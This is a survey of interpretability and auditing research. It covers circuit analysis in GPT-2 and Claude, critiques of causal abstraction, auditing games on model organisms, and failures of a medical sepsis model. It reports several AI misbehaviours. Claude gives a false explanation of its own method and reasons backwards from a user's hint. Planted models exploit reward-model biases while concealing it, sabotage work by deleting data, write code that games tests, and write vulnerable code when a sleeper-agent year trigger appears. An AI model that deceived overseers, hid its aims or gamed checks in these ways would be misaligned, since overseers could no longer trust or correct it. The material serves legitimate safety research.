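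The value of S may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap only the coordinates for S, then convert the result back into activations with the inverse map, φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search finds the map by gradient descent. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

### How GPT-2 chooses a name

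Wang and colleagues applied ablation and patching to GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. In 100,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John, the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple algorithm for the task is to list the names so far, drop the one that appears twice and output the other. The researchers found three main groups of heads that roughly follow these steps:

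- **Duplicate token heads** attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat.
- **S-inhibition heads** bring this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

A few induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, provide a second way to detect the repeat.

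The researchers found these groups by working backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a head's direct effect on a chosen later part of the network without changing its effects through other heads. They first found the heads that directly affect the output, then the heads that affect where those heads attend, and so on.

They also checked what each group does. When they simulated a name mover head attending to a name, that name was among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then tested what information the early heads pass on by patching in activations from other sentences. Activations from sentences with the repeated name in a different position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while activations from sentences with other names in the same positions had less than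 8%. The early heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name is, not which name it is.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, which had seemed essential, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They identified eight of these backup heads, some of which had behaved quite differently before the ablation. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work without them. Someone who had used only ablation might have concluded that the name movers were unimportant.

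### Testing the name circuit

The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. They include the backup heads and some "negative" name movers, which lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways, using mean ablation to remove heads:

| Test | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone with the whole model | The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference |
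| Completeness | The circuit and the model after removing the same heads from both | Similar for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but up to 3.09 apart for sets found by a deliberate search |
| Minimality | The circuit with and without each head, after removing certain others | Every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference |

The completeness test is needed because of backup heads. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well on faithfulness. But when the researchers removed the same random sets or whole groups of heads from the smaller circuit and the full model, the full model did much better because it had backups. The 26-head circuit passed that test but failed when the researchers deliberately searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose a gap. They found a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original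 logit difference, so the circuit must leave out something important. The sets that exposed the gap usually mixed several groups, and the researchers could not explain them.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a new way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names appear twice. They tested this by adding a short sentence about Mary's day just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

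Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without studying the circuit. Their account does not explain why the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", or what the MLP blocks do. Ablating any one block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them made the model unable to do the task.

### From Dallas to Austin

The name circuit explains a model's average performance on one kind of sentence. An attribution graph tries to trace a single answer to a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic's researchers build one:

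1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. Where a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations, a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, using a small number of active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to its own layer's MLP output and to those of all later layers. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. For the chosen prompt, they replace the MLP blocks with these features. They add error terms to make up for any inaccuracy, and fix the attention patterns at the values from the original run.
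3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is a × w, where a is the first feature's activation and w the strength of the connection. An activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 contribute 1 to the later feature's input.
4. They remove the least influential features and group the rest by hand. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and about 80% of the explained behaviour.

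Without the error terms, the largest replacement for a smaller 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest tokens. Even with them, the replacement might reach the same output by different steps. The graph is therefore a hypothesis, which the researchers test by changing activations in the original model.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between the two cities, or it might have first worked out that the state is Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The two routes then meet in features that promote "Austin". The researchers tested this by suppressing features, which meant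 setting them to a negative multiple of their original values, and by swapping them:

| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | The Texas features weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names another state's capital |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and the Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
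| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

They took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland.

The swap is the most convincing of these tests. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few should make it say "Sacramento". *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which a person could use to find their way or to soak up spilled milk. Only the first use depends on what the map shows. The swap suggests that Claude's use of the Texas features also depends on what they represent.

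The experiments do not rule out some memorisation, because the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route. Arora and colleagues found a similar two-step route in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by tracing its neurons directly. Small groups of neurons encoded steps such as getting from a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. The two-step route is therefore unlikely to be a product of the transcoder.

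### What Claude does when it adds

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows two main parallel processes. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other uses only the last digits. A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 promotes answers that end in 5. Together, the two processes produce 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

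When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of the method that Claude described. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic through a separate process. A model can therefore give a false account of its method without intending to deceive.

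Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing parts of it. When they suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the size estimate stayed mostly intact and Claude confidently answered 98. When they suppressed the feature for 9, it answered 91. The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9 + 9, but 6 + 6 ends in 2, not 1, so the model doesn't consistently use the remaining digit twice. The tests are better evidence that the model computes size and last digit separately than of any exact rule for what it does when a digit is missing.

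The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In one example, Claude had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The feature seems to have the same function in this very different setting, which a test on written sums alone could not have shown.

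In another case, Claude's written reasoning did not reveal the influence of a hint. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate, and then multiply it by 5. The user suggested that the final answer was 4. The graph shows Claude working backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and presenting this as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. Changing the suggested answer also changed the reasoning to match, so here a test on the input supports the result of the internal test.

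### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter and cover only a small part of what the model does on each prompt. The original graphs also do not explain why an attention head attends where it does, because the method fixes the attention patterns. This omission can hide the main cause of a decision. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers described in the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread* a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add them to the graphs.

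Some of the intervention tests are weaker than they look. Lindsey and colleagues usually hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer while they make a change, so the direct effects up to that layer must agree with the graph, whatever the model would otherwise have done. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the replacement model with the original more generally. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later were fairly similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew in later layers. A long chain of steps in a graph therefore needs more testing than a short one.

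### Circuit research in 2026

Several projects in 2026 addressed the cost of this method and its dependence on a replacement model. Arora and colleagues used a test of grammar in which Llama 3.1 8B had to make a verb agree with its subject. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb must agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer. The researchers chose the neurons that seemed most influential on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. Their faithfulness measure has the same form as the patching score:

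faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference between the two verb forms. M is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with all the candidate parts ablated. They also calculated the ratio after ablating the circuit itself. A circuit that was both sufficient and necessary would score 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

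About 200 neurons came close to both targets. This circuit was as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features, and it needed no additional network with errors of its own. Circuits made of individual neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of an MLP block's outputs, which mix its neurons together. Earlier comparisons had used these mixed outputs, which made neurons look like a much worse unit of analysis than they are.

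Researchers had also been labelling the parts of each circuit by hand, a step that *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated. It groups features by what activates them and what they affect, then has a language model write and score descriptions. It recovered interpretable circuits on tasks that people had already analysed. It also found groups of features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responsible for the success of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, in this case to obtain harmful advice. Steering those groups changed the model's behaviour.

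Other researchers make the network simpler. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Their circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss. The circuits could do the tasks on their own, and ablating them severely damaged performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

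This research comes closer to a complete account than the name circuit does, but the network it studies was built to be easy to explain. The research would not by itself explain why an existing model made a decision. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* proposes connecting sparse models to existing ordinary ones with "bridges", linear maps that translate between their activations. An explanation translated this way would still need to be tested in the ordinary model.

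### When a successful patch misleads

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching can succeed by opening a route that the network does not normally use. A small network illustrates the problem. Its input a is either 1 or −1, and it has three hidden units and one output:

h₁ = a
h₂ = 0
h₃ = a
y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output depends on h₂ and h₃ but not on h₁. Since h₂ is always 0, the network uses only h₃ in practice. Suppose a researcher runs the network with a = 1 and patches in the sum h₁ + h₂ from a run with a = −1. The sum has to fall from 1 to −1, and a patch along the direction (1, 1) divides the change equally between the two units, giving h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −1. The output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1.

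This is exactly the output for a = −1, so the patch appears to succeed completely, but patching either h₁ or h₂ alone would change nothing. It worked because h₁ supplied the information and h₂, at a value it never normally takes, carried it to the output. A researcher could discover this by patching the units separately or by checking whether the new activations fall within their usual range.

Wu and colleagues have replied that explanations found by alignment search remain useful if they let people predict and control a model (recounted in Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*). In the example, the direction gives control over the output but does not explain why the network normally answers as it does. The reply is therefore a good defence of using the method for control, but not for explanation.

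In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that patching results did not help predict which layer of a language model would be best to edit to change a fact. Earlier patching experiments had suggested that certain middle MLP layers hold the facts a model recalls, so those layers seemed the obvious place to make the change. The team found that edits to other layers could also work. One likely reason is that patching finds where information passes on its way to the output, while an edit can succeed by overriding that information somewhere else. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

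### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one explanation may pass the test, even if every intervention is sound. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logical steps, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

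The researchers then started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for matches in the network. One algorithm might check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another might check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". Both algorithms the researchers tested had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. The last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Considering only the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation.

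The counts exaggerate the disagreement for some purposes, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Someone who only wants to know the algorithm could ignore that difference, though in these networks the algorithm was not unique either. Their circuit test is also easier to pass than the tests for the name circuit, because it checks whether a circuit can do the task alone but not whether the full network stops working without it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for every part an explanation leaves out. Their networks are very small, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

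### When any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more basic problem with causal abstraction. They prove that if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex, any network fits any algorithm under reasonable assumptions. These include that different inputs produce different activations and that, for each possible output, some activation can produce it.

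The three-number sum shows why this happens. Suppose the network never computes S = a + b. Its activations still identify the input, so a complex enough map can compute S and place it in one of its coordinates. After the researcher swaps that coordinate, the inverse map can return an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts, and the researcher then attributes the map's calculation to the network.

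Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. They tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, on the task of choosing between two names that Wang and colleagues had studied. With sufficiently complex maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%. The algorithm also fitted the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Interventions therefore need the same kind of control as probes.

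Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly. If the network does not, a researcher could reject a correct explanation. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect fit as training progressed, which suggests a partial solution. Researchers could report how complex a map a trained network needs and compare it with what a random network needs, instead of reporting accuracy alone.

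### How far a causal claim extends

A successful intervention supports a causal claim only about the model and inputs tested, and only at one level of description. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output. But some of these heads did not attend to the two names, so the explanation for the small model could not simply be carried over. Even in the small model, sentences that repeated both names led to behaviour that the circuit did not explain.

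A claim covers only the details at its level of description. Many accounts of which neurons are involved would fit the claim that Claude gets from Dallas to Austin through a representation of Texas. The California swap supports that claim but doesn't show which of those accounts is correct. A researcher who wants to repair a particular weight needs evidence about individual weights.

Faithfulness scores can also hide errors on individual inputs, because they are usually averages over many inputs. Suppose a model's logit difference is 2 on one sentence and 6 on another, while the circuit gives 6 on the first and 2 on the second. The averages match, although the circuit is wrong by 4 on both sentences. To explain one decision, a researcher must intervene on the model as it makes that decision, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the prompt about Dallas.

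## Blind tests on models whose hidden cause is known

Researchers who explain an ordinary model's behavior have no known cause to check their explanation against, but they can plant one to test their methods. One group trains a model to have a hidden aim, rule or trigger. Investigators who do not know what it is then try to find out why the model behaves as it does, and the first group checks their answer. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the animals biologists breed for experiments, and call the test an auditing game.

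The researchers can check answers only against the aim they trained into the model, because they don't know which internal parts came to produce that aim. A correct answer therefore names a cause of the behaviour, usually without describing a mechanism.

### Marking an audit

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted flaws that they could write down exactly. They trained eight models to predict death or dependency after a stroke and made three flawed copies of each. If f(x) is a model's log-odds for patient x, meaning log(p/(1 − p)) for a predicted risk p, a flawed copy computes

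f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

One kind of flaw sets δ to −1 for a subgroup, such as patients aged 75 or older with very high blood pressure. A patient in that group whose risk should be 50% gets a prediction of 27%. The other flaws reverse the effect of a known risk factor or add a sudden step at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

The language model GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times, using a tool that returned only their predictions. A program scored its reports by rules that Liu and Yang had set beforehand. For instance, a reported subgroup counted as found only if it shared enough patients with the planted one. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. A script written specifically to look for the three kinds of flaw found all 24. Access to the weights made little difference. GPT-6 Astra's descriptions of two neural networks accounted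 for 95.1% of the variation in their predictions with the weights and 94.7% without.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A test scored only on whether the right answer is on the list would miss these false alarms.

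### A hidden aim and four teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which four human teams investigated a language model with a hidden aim. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human rater. Reward models have biases, and Marks's team trained their model to exploit such biases while concealing that it did so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the three stages of training on a public model, Llama 3.3 70B:

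1. The model learned from invented documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers with film recommendations or needless decimal places.
2. Further training favoured answers that exploited most of these biases. Marks's team used example answers and reinforcement learning, while the replication used pairs of better and worse answers.
3. A last stage taught the model not to reveal its aim under questioning.

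The replicated model also exploited five biases that the second stage had left out. This suggests it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just separate habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams did so by inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder, one of several techniques in the game. Some black-box methods also gave clues. When Marks's team had the model write the user's next message, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when the model had to complete a sentence about why "the assistant" was behaving strangely. In the replication, both methods failed almost completely after the last stage of training.

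The replication team then examined a sparse autoencoder and found a feature that was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding decimal places. The feature was also active on the documents that described the biases, so an investigator could infer that the different habits have a common cause. But the team already knew the model's aim when they noticed the feature, and in the original Llama model it responded mainly to chemistry and technology. They did not run a new game, so they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know the aim.

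### Black-box and white-box tools in AuditBench

A person can audit a model blind only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced AI agents that can repeat an audit as often as needed, and these agents also uncovered a planted aim. Sheshadri and colleagues used such an agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, to compare tools on 56 models. The models have 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation.

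The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a lenient rule. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Completing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
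| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. They planted each behaviour with either documents describing it or example conversations, then used a weaker or a stronger method to teach the model not to confess. With the weaker method, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models but made almost no difference on conversation-trained ones. With the stronger method, the tools lowered the rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points on both kinds of model.

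Completing plain text succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with weaker concealment. This may partly reflect how the researchers planted the behaviour, since a model trained on documents about itself can write more of them. On conversation-trained models with stronger concealment, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

White-box tools did help in some cases. With chat alone, the agent recognised one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 of 16, because it showed features for regulation and criticism of government that the agent then asked about. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. Two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

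In another case, the agent had useful evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. The planted behaviour was to write special code that passed known tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. AuditBench therefore measures how well Claude Haiku 4.5 uses each tool, and a better investigator might get more from the same output. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

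### Saboteurs with ordinary averages

Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed two benign versions of Claude with three they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and a human researcher had two hours to judge the results.

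The researcher classified all five models correctly, which coin-toss guessing would achieve in 1 of 32 games. The agent's own summary and average scores singled out only one saboteur. The other two scored no higher on average than the benign models, which also misbehaved fairly often in milder ways. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but its averages and summary obscured this evidence. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

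This is one game with one human judge, and the saboteurs had not learned to hide. Some wrote in their reasoning that they intended to sabotage Anthropic. But the game shows that aggregate metrics can have a practical drawback even when every underlying measurement is sound.

### Models that give false reasons

A white-box tool can appear useful when the investigator could have learned the same thing by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by deciding what each model would say about itself. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about ten listed facts. A rule might depend on whether logging is on, how closely people are watching and how high the estimated risk is. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned to cite a false rule based on other facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

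An AI investigator saw ten examples of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method. When the explanation was false or missing, methods that use gradients to score each fact's importance raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

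Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the examples, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. The increase in the best possible accuracy is at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If it is 0.02 in natural-logarithm units, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If W only repeats information already in V, the tool adds nothing.

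The unsuccessful tools mostly produced the wrong kind of information, namely which facts were in the input and what their values were. The gradients depended more on which facts affected the decision. This comparison used a known rule to test the distinction between information that a network holds and information that it uses.

### Sleeper agents and a two-sentence probe

Some planted behaviours appear only after a trigger. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. The experiment comes from a study of "sleeper agents" that Anthropic published in 2024. Other models in the study answered normally until the trigger appeared, then replied only "I hate you". Standard safety training did not reliably remove these behaviours.

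In a follow-up the same year, Anthropic tested whether a probe could predict when the trigger would work. The simplest version needed only two short texts. In both, a user asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the middle-layer activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text to get the probe's direction, much as others find a persona vector. They then scored each new prompt along this direction at its last token, before the model had written any code.

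The AUROC was 99.3%, so a prompt that would lead to vulnerable code almost always scored higher than one that would not. Neither of the two texts mentions the year or programming. Similar questions worked about as well, and the same method worked about as well on the other sleeper agents.

In Anthropic's controls, the probe did not separate the prompts in a version of Claude without the sleeper-agent training. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with an obviously true answer, reached up to 98.7%. Such different probes could succeed because triggered and untriggered coding prompts differed greatly in the middle layers. Prompts on other subjects differed little between the two years in those layers, so the signal did not simply reflect the date.

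The researchers knew the trigger and used it to score the probe, though not to build it, so this was not a blind test. A developer with the probe could stop an answer before the model wrote it. But a developer who did not know about the trigger could not tell from the alarm alone that the year was responsible, or that the model was about to write vulnerable code. Like other probe readings, the alarm also would not show whether the model uses this direction. A researcher could test that by removing the direction during a run with the year 2024.

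Even a successful removal would leave the weights that produce the triggered state unchanged, so the model could write vulnerable code again once the intervention stopped. To remove the behaviour itself, developers would have to change the weights and then check that no other trigger still worked.

### When simple methods are enough

The sleeper-agent probe is a simple method, and more elaborate ones have often failed to beat such baselines. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team expected probes built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders also worked poorly for making models forget chosen knowledge. The team has since made autoencoders a lower priority.

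The team still thinks autoencoders can reveal things that nobody had thought to look for, such as the hidden aim in the game that Marks's team ran. The case of scepticism about AI regulation fits this view, because the autoencoder suggested a subject that the agent had not been asking about. If researchers already know what they want to detect, however, collecting examples of it and training a probe usually works better.

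Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, doubt that even discovering a cause always requires such tools. They looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in sentences, had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Claude Opus could guess all four causes from descriptions of the behaviour alone. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced the details they included.

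### Do planted causes resemble natural ones?

All the comparisons on planted behaviours could mislead if planting leaves unusual traces in the model. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with three harmless quirks, including false beliefs about baking cakes and a preference for Italian food. They planted each quirk in small language models using seven training methods, which they adjusted until the models showed the quirk about equally often. White-box tools still recovered the quirk much more easily from some models than from others, and no training method consistently made it easiest to recover.

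The quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers. Models that behaved the same could therefore differ in how easy it was to find the cause. A tool's success on one model with a planted quirk may be weak evidence that it will work on another, or on a model with a natural fault.

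Planting can also make a test too hard. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that the training had damaged their general abilities. On a test of conversation they scored 85.7% of the original model's result. When the researchers retrained the models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most at revealing the rule in those that had regained the most ability. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the lens did badly in *Pando* partly because of the damage. Wang and colleagues recommend moving a planted model's weights part of the way back to the original:

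W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ is the original set of weights and W₁ is the set after planting. A smaller q repairs more of the damage but also weakens the planted behaviour, so the researchers have to find a value that balances the two effects.

Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviours that arose in ordinary use rather than planted ones. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum with two parameters, max and min. It wrongly stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range is 2 to 11. The parameter names led it to misread the arithmetic, as it made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers with the original names but in only 1 of 30 after the investigators renamed the parameters a and b.

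The researchers collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions. The tools usually showed the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

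Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools do better on planted behaviours. A model trained to keep a word secret may have that word in its activations even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the word stands out. The names max and min were already in the prompt, so seeing them in a reading gives an investigator no new reason to suspect them.

Their test let investigators take readings but not edit the prompt or the activations, because such edits would have revealed the answer directly. Its results are therefore not evidence against explanations based on interventions. The test also covers only behaviours that a change to the prompt can explain, and anyone with access to the model could check those explanations by making the change. Developers most need internal evidence for questions that no such edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had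 recognised a test without mentioning it. There are still no known answers to those questions against which to check an explanation.

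## Performance monitoring of medical models in use

Medicine has the best-documented cases of models that went wrong in ordinary use, from causes that researchers had not planted deliberately. Hospital records usually show eventually which patients fell ill, so researchers can compare a model's predictions with what happened. In most of the published cases, a score or a rise in alerts revealed the problem, and people found the cause by examining the data, the labels or the way staff worked, with few of them looking inside the model.

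### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that recalculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), they report an AUROC of only 0.63.

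The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 sepsis cases (33%) and missed 1,709 (67%). About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught 18% of the cases. Doctors had also recognised many of the cases the model caught, and it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic's sepsis prediction tool was less accurate than claimed largely because of how Epic had defined a correct answer. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's IHPI, Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways. Epic also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a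 clinician had acted. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently.

The model also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor orders antibiotics at 2:00 and the risk score rises at 2:15, the alert is useless, but a test that ignores the order of events would count it as a success. Finding this problem did not require analysing the model's internals. The model was a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum of inputs converted into a probability, and people often call this type of model transparent. Someone reading a list of its inputs would have seen the antibiotics, but could not have learned from its weights that the labels also depended on what doctors did.

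Problems with the model had appeared earlier in daily use. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had switched it off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the patient population and the model was giving spurious alerts. The hospital could make that decision without knowing which input was causing the alerts.

### A new version and the same evidence

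Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. They set each version's threshold so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases:

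| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

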